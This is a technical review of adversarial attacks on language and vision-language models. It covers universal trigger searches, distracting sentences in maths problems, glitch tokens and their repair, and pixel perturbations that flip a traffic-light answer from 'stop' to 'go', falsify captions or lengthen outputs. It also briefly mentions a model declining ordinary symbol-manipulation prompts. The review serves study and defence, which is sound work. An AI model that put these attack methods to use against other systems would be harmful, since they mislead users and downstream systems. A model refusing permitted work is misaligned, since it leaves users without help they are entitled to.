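An attacker who has to repeat the search for every input needs continued access to the model. Wallace and colleagues looked instead for universal triggers, short strings that cause the same error whatever text they accompany. Their search minimises the average loss on a chosen wrong output $\tilde y$ over many inputs $x$:

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde y,\, f(t;x))\big],$$

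where $t$ is the trigger and $f(t;x)$ is the model's output for the two joined together. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and replaces the tokens step by step, using the gradient to make a shortlist for each position.

A search for words that make a film review classifier answer wrongly found "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing these three words before positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

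Some triggers also worked on models not used in the search. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues took pairs where the second sentence did follow and put the word "nobody" at the start of that sentence. Accuracy fell from about 89% to below 0.2% in the two models used for the search, and from 90.88% to 0.50% in a third model.

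This edit may change the question, because a reader who sees "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" might reasonably take the sentence as a denial. But the word "championship" does not change the meaning in this way, and it lowered accuracy in all three models to below 1%.

The training data better explains these failures. In the models' training examples, certain words occurred mostly in pairs of sentences that contradicted each other, and "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues produced similar failures without using gradients, by adding words with such associations. One of these words, "tv", lowered one model's accuracy to 1.45%. The models had evidently learned to rely more on individual words than on the relation between the sentences.

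Word associations explained less when a model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. For "where" questions, Wallace and colleagues added a string of words that included "new york". The model under attack chose New York in 46.7% of cases, while three other models did so in 6% to 9%. When the researchers shortened each question to just "where", the attack on the first model always succeeded. That model apparently treated any phrase that could name a place as a possible answer.

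The same search worked on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A meaningless string of six tokens, found on the smallest version, led that version to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and the rate was 58% in a version about three times as large. Researchers have since used this kind of search to try to get chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

Strings like these are easy to notice, so *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for triggers that read like ordinary English. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim. Both papers test their triggers on text classifiers. No published study appears to have tested the 2019 triggers on current language models, and a trigger that exploits the quirks of one training set has no obvious reason to work on those models.

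### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

An attacker without access to gradients has to work from the model's answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems. Running a reasoning model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so they searched for edits that caused wrong answers on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried those edits on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

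The search used three models. GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after a problem and checked that the problem itself stayed the same. DeepSeek V3 then answered the altered problem, and a third model compared its answer with the known solution. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o was given the failed attempt and tried again, up to 20 times.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the researchers began with 2,000 problems and set aside the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong without any change. The search found edits that made V3 fail on 574 (35%) of the remaining 1,618. R1 answered about 114 (20%) of those 574 altered problems wrongly.

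Roughly 55 of these 114 cases were real failures, about 3% of the problems that the search began with. Although GPT-4o had checked each edit, human reviewers found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the one that people worked out.

Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences from the successful edits that could be added to any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, one is a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one is a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They added each sentence to 225 new problems and ran every problem several times. The table shows how many times more often the models erred on these problems than on the unaltered ones. Results are matched to sentences on the assumption that the study lists both in the same order. The second model, Qwen-32B,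 is smaller than R1 and was trained on its outputs.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Remark about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Hint of 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row, a threefold rise in errors, is prominent in the study's summary. For R1, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems in 225 to about ten. The altered problems also had three chances to fail, because a problem counts as a failure if any of the three added sentences produces an error. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, three independent runs with no added sentence would produce at least one error in about 4.4% of problems. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence that the sentences had any effect.

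The rows for single sentences are more informative and show at most a doubling. The summary also claims that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But if the order in the table is right, the remark had no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the distilled model.

### Whether the problem stays the same

The study gives an example for each sentence, and checking the arithmetic shows that the examples are quite different kinds of failure. In the example with cats, the problem is to find the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. The right answer is 7/128, but with the unrelated remark about cats added, the model answered 7/32.

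The savings advice comes after a problem about a shop. Kim spends \$25,000 to open it, has expenses of \$1,500 a month and recovers her opening costs in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be \$4,000, but with the added advice the model answered \$4,625. That would be correct if Kim saved a fifth of her profit, since her monthly profit would be \$3,125 and she would have \$2,500 left to recover her costs. The model seems to have read the advice as part of the problem. A careful person would probably ignore it, but it isn't obviously irrelevant in a problem about money.

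In the third example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Bob therefore weighs four times as much as Jim, or 160 pounds. The study lists the answer as 171.43 before the edit and 160 after it, so the supposed attack produced the right answer.

Models can fail by trusting the hint of 175. One problem in the study asks for the side of a triangle, and R1 correctly answered 61 without the hint. With the hint, it ran into contradictions in its working, noted that the problem suggested a value near 175, and answered 175. This error has more to do with deferring to the user than with distraction.

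R1's response to that triangle problem also grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Across all the problems, adding a sentence to the problem made 28.0% of R1's responses at least one and a half times as long, and 16.2% at least twice as long. For the distilled model, the figures were 42.2% and 32.5%. Response length doubled in 9.9% of cases for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Longer responses cost more and take longer even when the answer is right. But response length also varies between runs of the same prompt, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often responses to an unaltered problem would cross the same thresholds by chance.

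### Irrelevant text and newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the cat experiment on models from 2026. Several newer studies test related changes, but none searches for the text that does the most harm.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares kinds of irrelevant text in school mathematics problems. Filler that contained digits lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points when they reasoned step by step. Filler without digits made no detectable difference. Irrelevant clauses that read like a natural part of the story lowered accuracy the most, by roughly ten points in both conditions. This is consistent with the results for R1, where the two sentences containing numbers raised the error rate and the remark about cats apparently didn't.

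*DAGGER* (2026) also finds that distractors do the most harm when they resemble the problem. The worst distractors were quantities that belonged to another person or thing in the story, which led to error rates of 46% to 94%. Reasoning models were less affected than standard models, but they still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points of accuracy and used about five times as many tokens.

The strongest models of early 2026 seem harder to disturb. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 fixed transformations to mathematics problems, including unusual text layouts. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it declined most of the prompts that required it to manipulate symbols. A model with a small average loss can still do much worse after particular changes. Gemini scored 99% on a set of competition problems when the text wound back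 and forth horizontally, but 65% when the same text ran vertically. A search could look for such weak points, so small average losses from fixed changes don't rule out a damaging edit.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An edit can also spoil a model's explanation while leaving its answer correct. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for such edits. They had each model answer before explaining, so the explanation couldn't influence the answer. Their experiment therefore tests how reliably models justify an answer they have already given. It can't show whether a model that reasons first, as R1 normally does, would reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

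Their search maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{opt}} = \mathcal L_c - \lambda\,\mathcal L_a,$$

where $\mathcal L_c$ measures how far the explanation departs from the original one and $\mathcal L_a$ does the same for the answer. The weight $\lambda$ allows for the different lengths of the two parts. The program inserts random tokens into the question, equal to 20% of its length, and then uses gradients to decide which of them to replace and with what. A language model rejects replacements that seem to change the question's meaning. After five rounds, GPT-3.5 judges whether the explanation is still sound.

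A second version of the attack uses projected gradient descent to change the question's embeddings instead of its tokens. This shows how the model responds to changes smaller than any token swap.

The table covers questions that each model answered correctly before the edit. The figures are percentages, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems and one set of common-sense questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of the two outcomes that Jiang and colleagues report.

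| Model | Edit | Answer and explanation right | Only answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Tokens | 56.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| | Embeddings | 29.3 | 15.2 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Tokens | 46.0 | 11.9 | 42.1 |
| | Embeddings | 77.2 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | Tokens | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.1 |
| | Embeddings | 67.5 | 5.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens | 54.1 | 3.7 | 42.2 |
| | Embeddings | 22.3 | 8.8 | 68.9 |
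| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tokens | 42.2 | 11.1 | 46.7 |
| | Embeddings | 30.0 | 15.2 | 54.8 |

In every row of the table, the edits made the answer wrong more often than they disrupted the reasoning alone, even though the search was designed to preserve the answer. Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise that models often keep the right answer while their reasoning breaks down.

Random token edits also cause most of the errors that searched edits cause. On GSM8K, random insertions led Llama-3-8B to give a right answer with a wrong explanation in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the full method. They made the answer wrong in another 40.9%, compared with 46.3% after the search. The gap between random and searched edits was much larger for the news classifier in the HotFlip experiments.

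One reason may be that a random token can damage the question on its own. In one printed example, an inserted word splits the number 48, so Mr. Guzman buys "4 preferred8 doughnuts". In another, the fragment "amps-bal" is inserted just before "and Jessica has 2 blue balloons". The model counts Amps-bal as another child with two balloons, and the sentence might well confuse a person too.

Jiang and colleagues asked people to compare 50 altered questions from each set with the originals. The meaning was unchanged in 98% of the simplest mathematics problems, 94% of the GSM8K problems and 88% of the common-sense questions. On the common-sense questions, token edits led Qwen2.5-7B to give a right answer with a wrong explanation in only 4.9% of cases, while 12% of the sampled questions had changed meaning. Questions whose meaning had changed could therefore account for many of the failures.

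The results are also uncertain because GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanations were sound, and it agreed with people about 80% of the time. Its disagreement rate of about 20% was higher than the rate at which any model in the token experiments gave a right answer with a wrong explanation. One of the study's published examples of success also doesn't meet its own definition of success. In that problem, Alyssa gives away seven puppies and has five left, so she began with 12. The model answers 15, but its explanation correctly arrives at 12.

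Some of the altered questions also misled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which the search had not used. Both are old models, and the study did not test any newer commercial ones.

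## Single tokens and short inputs that produce nonsense or endless output

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that barely appeared in a model's training data and that triggers abnormal output. A user can type one by accident, without the searches described so far, which look for damaging combinations of tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while studying the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. When they grouped the tokens by their embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same strange strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the opening space is part of each token). Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

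When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions was less predictable. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk", but when they reran the prompt it often said it did not understand, even though the answer should not have changed at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores and that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

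A missing space can produce a glitch token. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-003, another model from the GPT-3 family, about the game studio Nitrome. The tokeniser split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. When they deleted one space, the tokeniser produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry instead.

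### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, and often from different text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Each merge adds an entry to the vocabulary, so a username that appears thousands of times in a copy of an internet forum can become a single token. The intermediate pieces also stay in the vocabulary, such as " TheNitrome" from the merges that built " TheNitromeFan", even if hardly any text contains the shorter string on its own.

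The developers then train the model on other text, which may leave out the forum. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Otherwise the only change comes from weight decay, a rule that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If $e_0$ is the random starting embedding, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the embedding after $T$ steps without the token is

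$$e_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0.$$

With $\eta\lambda = 0.00003$, for example, 100,000 steps reduce the embedding to about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting values. In both cases the embedding carries no information about the string, and the model has no other access to the token's letters. Later layers therefore receive an input they were never trained to process.

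The model also has difficulty writing the token. Each training step teaches it to give low scores to tokens that don't come next, and nothing raises the score of a token that never does. When asked to repeat a glitch token, the model can't recognise it in the prompt and has been trained not to produce it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide the best evidence for this explanation. They used the embeddings to pick the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, then gave the model prompts that should make it repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Several models in their study share a tokeniser but learned from different text:

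| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokeniser from the same text they used to train the model, and very few tokens went untrained. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it has many more untrained tokens. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia and OLMo are about equally large. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Because OLMo's training text is public, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it, and the counts closely matched their estimates from the embeddings.

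In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat processes tokens after the embedding, using 6,425 tokens that the model failed to repeat and the same number of normal tokens. Internal activity differed most in layers 19 to 31, near the output. They conclude that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the model. This is plausible, but late layers largely determine the next token, so their activity would differ between right and wrong answers whatever the cause.

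### How many tokens are affected

Estimates of the number of glitch tokens vary widely. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary, while Zhang and colleagues found 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary, in the chat version. Chat training is unlikely to explain a more than 300-fold difference, but the studies also used different tests. Land and Bartolo tested only suspicious tokens and counted a token only if the model gave it a very low probability, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested every token and counted any that the model failed to repeat exactly.

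A failure to repeat a token doesn't show that training missed it. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed this when they narrowed the GPT vocabulary to 374 problematic tokens. They described about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Most of the "merely confused" tokens were parts of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

Li and colleagues used a still broader test. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they classed it as a glitch token after a single failure. The models use three tokenisers with 182,517 entries in total, of which 7,895 were glitch tokens. Some failures were mild. Most of GPT-4's mistakes in repeating tokens involved strings of punctuation, such as "]!=", which it returned as "]=!=". Other failures were more serious. The open model Vicuna-13B, for example, spelled "doesn" as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n".

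These tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that glitch tokens matter in practice. But most of that 2% probably consists of normal tokens that the models handle badly when asked to spell or count, since training can hardly have missed tokens that common in ordinary text. Land and Bartolo's stricter test usually flags between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, and people seldom write most of those strings.

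### Finding them without testing every token

Li and colleagues report that testing a whole vocabulary typically took them more than a week. Ranking tokens by their embeddings makes most of that testing unnecessary. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, they confirmed 191 problem tokens, 175 of which were among the 2% that their ranking had picked out.

Glitch tokens tend to lie close together, and Li and colleagues' tool, GlitchHunter, uses this to find them. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests samples from each one. It then keeps the clusters where it finds glitch tokens and repeats the process. This took about 80% less time than testing every token and raised few false alarms, but on average it found only 63.2% of the glitch tokens.

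GlitchProber, a method by Zhang and colleagues, labels a small sample of tokens by testing them and records the model's internal activity for each. It then trains a simple classifier on these records and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed tokens and false alarms, was 0.86 across five open models, where 1 is perfect.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model uncertain. Their tool asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and calculates the entropy of its prediction,

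$$H(t) = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of writing token $v$ next. The entropy is zero if the model is certain and about 6.9 if it considers 1,000 tokens equally likely. To avoid calculating it for every token, Wu and colleagues estimate it from the gradient, as HotFlip does for swaps, and consider only the 32 nearest neighbours at each step, where the estimate is more reliable.

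Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked were glitch tokens, as were about 368 of the next 1,000. The first figure was 10.5% higher than the best earlier method's. A token counted only if the model failed to repeat it in three differently worded prompts, which removes some accidental failures. GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's predictions uncertain (high entropy), so it may miss tokens that the model confidently gets wrong. For example, ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

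Some glitch tokens may be detectable without running the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the matrix that produces the final token scores in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and identified a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. Finding one known token is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows that OpenAI's newer vocabularies still contain glitch tokens.

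### Repair by splitting the token differently

A glitch token's letters usually also appear in shorter tokens that the model knows well. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses these shorter tokens to repair the input without changing the model. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but takes "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, for a game about building forts.

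The first attempted fix was to delete the tokeniser rules that create glitch tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but harmed 9.7% of the normal ones, so the total number of failures rose. Normal tokens were harmed because the tokeniser builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevented the tokeniser from producing the normal token "Infrastructure".

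GlitchPatch instead lets the tokeniser finish and then replaces only the glitch tokens. For each one, a program lists the ways to write the same string with normal tokens, ranks them with a quick estimate and tests up to eight on the model. A replacement must let the model repeat, spell and count the string, and must then pass four further tests. The program stores successful replacements in a table, so using them later takes almost no extra time. The repair never changes normal tokens, so it can't harm them.

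The table gives the percentage of each model's vocabulary that failed. The last two columns use the broad test, in which a token fails if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

| Model | Failed to repeat | Failed any test | Failed any test after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.0 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.4 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
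| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 19.5 | 3.6 |

On average, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens. This result doesn't depend on the counting test, which models often fail for other reasons. Among tokens that the models couldn't repeat, GlitchPatch still repaired 82.2%. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models trained on instructions cope well with unusual splits. But the best split has to be found separately for each token. Always undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in the three models on which Tang and colleagues tried it.

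The program chooses replacements by how well the model repeats, spells and counts, and the final evaluation tests the same three skills with different wording. Performance on other tasks improved less. Tang and colleagues asked five models to answer questions about names containing glitch tokens, copy text exactly and complete identifiers in code. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

Earlier repair methods change what happens inside the model. GlitchProber pushes the internal activity for a glitch token towards the normal range. Zhang and colleagues report that this repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on five models, but Tang and colleagues measured 24.63% on ten. The two studies used different models and definitions of a glitch token, and Tang and colleagues developed a competing method. Of the other methods they tested, GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model,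 repaired the most, at 70.73%.

GlitchPatch has practical limits too. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B can't be written with normal tokens. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model's weights. Rebuilding it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

### Output that does not stop

Some of GPT-3's responses to glitch tokens turned into loops. When asked to repeat " attRot", the model wrote "h o l o w b y e l l o w" and then kept repeating "b y e l l o w".

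A language model has no built-in sense of how long a response should be. It writes until the software picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a limit set by the operator. If that token has probability $q_t$ at step $t$, the chance that the response is still running after $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{length}>n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-q_t).$$

In an ordinary response, $q_t$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. The model learned this pattern from finished responses in its training data. A string of meaningless letters has no obvious end, so $q_t$ may stay low throughout.

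Li and colleagues measured response length without setting a limit on it. Responses to glitch tokens averaged 198.56 tokens, compared with 59.34 for normal tokens, and the computation needed to generate a response rises roughly in proportion to its length. If the end-of-text probability $q_t$ were a constant $q$, the average length would be $1/q$, so $q$ would be about 0.5% for glitch tokens and 1.7% for normal ones.

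The average could be high because most responses were somewhat longer or because a few ran on almost without end. It would have been about the same if 3.4% of the responses to glitch tokens had continued for 4,096 tokens and the rest had been of normal length. The newer experiments with GlitchPatch cut off every response after 64 tokens, so they can't show which explanation is right. No one appears to have published a repeat of the length comparison on current models.

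Repetition can also reinforce itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found that the more often a sentence had already been repeated, the more likely a model was to repeat it again. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model is equally likely to repeat a phrase or move on, and that each repetition doubles the odds of another. The successive chances of repeating are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, and the chance that the model never moves on is

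$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{2^k}{2^k+1}\approx 0.21.$$

If the chance of another repetition stayed at 1/2, the model would always stop repeating eventually. If each repetition makes the next more likely, about one response in five would continue until it reached the operator's limit. A temperature of zero makes loops harder to escape because the software always picks the most probable continuation, even when another repetition is only slightly more probable than the alternative.

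Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report of an endless repetition loop in GPT-6, along with user reports of glitches in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. These reports suggest that commercial models still have the problem, but they don't show how common it is. A loop also doesn't prove that a glitch token caused it, since ordinary text can start one.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data.

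*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure on repeated tokens to the way models treat the first token of a text. Later tokens usually give the first token a lot of attention, so an early layer has to recognise which token comes first. Attention produces a weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$ of vectors from the current and earlier tokens, with weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. The first token has nothing before it, so its average is its own vector $v$. In a long run of identical tokens, every vector is the same $v$, so the average is also $v$ whatever the weights. The model then treats later copies of the token as if each were the first, which disturbs attention in all later layers. ChatGPT's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the same mechanism caused its failure.

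## Altered pixels in pictures shown to language models

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, so users can ask about a photograph or a chart. An attacker can alter either input to these multimodal models, and it is much easier to search for effective changes to pixels than to tokens.

The image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and computes an embedding for each. For example, one version of CLIP divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Another layer converts these embeddings into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the software places them beside the embeddings of the written question.

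A text embedding has to be one of the fixed entries in the vocabulary, but a picture embedding changes gradually with the pixels. Someone who can only send pictures can therefore adjust embeddings almost directly, which for text requires running the model oneself. The gradient is also more reliable for pictures. HotFlip's estimates often fail because swapping a token jumps to a distant embedding, but a colour value can change by 1/255, and the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every colour value, so the attacker can adjust all the values at once.

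### Changing "stop" to "go"

In January 2026, NVIDIA published an attack of this kind, with its code, in *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*. The attack targets PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google that joins the image encoder SigLIP to the language model Gemma 2. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the question is always "should I stop or go?" The model answers "stop" when the picture is unaltered.

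This is a white-box attack that changes only the picture. Its objective compares the scores that the model gives to two possible next tokens:

$$L(\delta) = z_{\text{stop}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{go}}(x+\delta).$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $\delta$ the perturbation. The loss is positive while "stop" is ahead and negative once "go" overtakes it, so the search tries to make it as low as possible. With projected gradient descent, each round updates the perturbation as follows:

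$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

NVIDIA doesn't state its budget $\epsilon$, but *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a study that includes open models, uses typical settings of 100 steps of 1/255 with a limit of 8/255. With these settings, a colour value could reach the limit after eight steps in the same direction. Further steps in that direction would have no effect, but the value could still move back if the gradient changed sign.

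NVIDIA ran 20 steps. The table's last column shows the score difference as a ratio of probabilities, calculated with the formula for next-token probabilities at a temperature of 1.

| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | Probability of "go" divided by that of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | 66 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | 730 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 | 2,470 |
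| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | 3,380 |

The answer changed to "go" between the fourth and eighth steps. After the fourth step, the score for "go" rose by only 1.9, while the score for "stop" fell by 7.6, so the later steps worked mostly by making the right answer less probable. The objective doesn't include the colour of the light, and NVIDIA didn't ask the model about it, so it is unclear whether the model took the light for green.

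When the researchers replaced "go" with "eject" in the objective, the model answered "eject". A classifier with two labels could only have confused "stop" with "go", but a language model can produce any word in its vocabulary, including words the rest of a driving system has no rule for. The experiment shows how the attack works, but it covers only one picture and one small model, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

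### Captions of the wrong scene

An altered picture can also harm people who had no part in altering it. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) considered an attacker who publishes altered pictures online, where other people find them and ask a model about them. They showed that the model's captions could contain false information or direct readers to a malicious website. They changed each color value by at most 1/255 of its full range, the smallest change that an ordinary digital picture can store.

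Newer studies mostly allow larger changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. A model with an ordinary CLIP encoder correctly described a baseball player getting ready to hit the ball, but after the attack it described a man in a wheelchair with luggage. Some encoders trained to resist such changes also failed. With one of them, the open model LLaVA described a vase of red roses as a green pepper and a red flower on a staircase. These are selected examples, and the attack only had to produce a wrong caption, not a particular one.

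*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes a search for perturbations that maximise the entropy of a model's predictions, rather than produce a particular wrong answer. GlitchMiner uses the same measure of uncertainty to find glitch tokens. When the researchers had full access to a group of open models, a single perturbation disrupted all of them. When they tried their pictures on commercial models, GPT-5.1 described a football match, while Gemini 3.0 reported corrupted static or noise. But these tests set no limit on the perturbation, so Gemini may have been right, and the results don't show that a small change would have the same effect.

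### Pictures that lengthen the answer

The pixels also affect the probability of the end-of-text token, so an attacker with the model's weights can search for a picture that makes the answer long by keeping that probability low.

*Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) tests pictures optimised to make four early models give long answers. With altered photographs from MS-COCO, answers averaged 319 tokens for BLIP, 227 for BLIP-2, 140 for InstructBLIP and 321 for MiniGPT-4. A one-sentence caption needs only ten or twenty. Random noise was not enough to make the answers this long.

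Long answers take much more time and energy on some models than on others. BLIP took about 5 seconds and 407 joules per picture, while MiniGPT-4 took 67 seconds and 2,113 joules to write almost the same number of tokens. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so these figures don't show how long a current model's answers would become. An operator can limit the extra time and energy by capping the length of answers.

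### Models with secret weights

The developers of most commercial models keep the weights secret, so attackers rely on transfer. They alter a picture until several public image encoders misread it, then show it to the commercial model, hoping its encoder makes the same mistake.

The usual method needs a source picture $x$, which people will see, and a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$, whose content the model should describe. With $M$ public encoders $f_1,\dots,f_M$, the search looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises the average similarity of their embeddings:

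$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Using several encoders makes the search less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one of them, but averaging their similarities doesn't prevent this entirely. Suppose one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three encoders, while another gives 0.5 on each. Both average 0.5, but the first works mainly on one encoder and is less likely to work on an unknown one. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract a penalty from the average in proportion to the variance, which is about 0.087 for the first perturbation and zero for the second. Their method, O-Attack, also crops the pictures differently in each round and randomly switches off parts of the encoders, so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact calculation.

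O-Attack uses three versions of CLIP as encoders. It succeeded in an average of 81.4% of cases across six commercial models. With fewer encoders, the rate fell as low as 60.0%, and adding a fourth raised it only to 82.2%.

Transfer probably works because separately trained encoders represent pictures in similar ways. Nie and colleagues compared the internal representations of several open models on 1,000 captioned pictures. The largest CLIP encoder they tested resembled the encoder of InternVL-3.5, another open model, more closely in some late layers than in the final one. O-Attack therefore matches the target picture in several late layers, whereas earlier methods mostly used only the last.

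Encoders differ in which parts of a picture affect them most. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) try to find the parts that matter to a multimodal model from its answers alone. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of the picture with a grey square, asks the model three questions about each covered version, and records how much the answers change. With 40 covered versions and one question about the original picture, this takes 121 queries. VISTA then uses eight public encoders to calculate a perturbation concentrated on the most influential parts.

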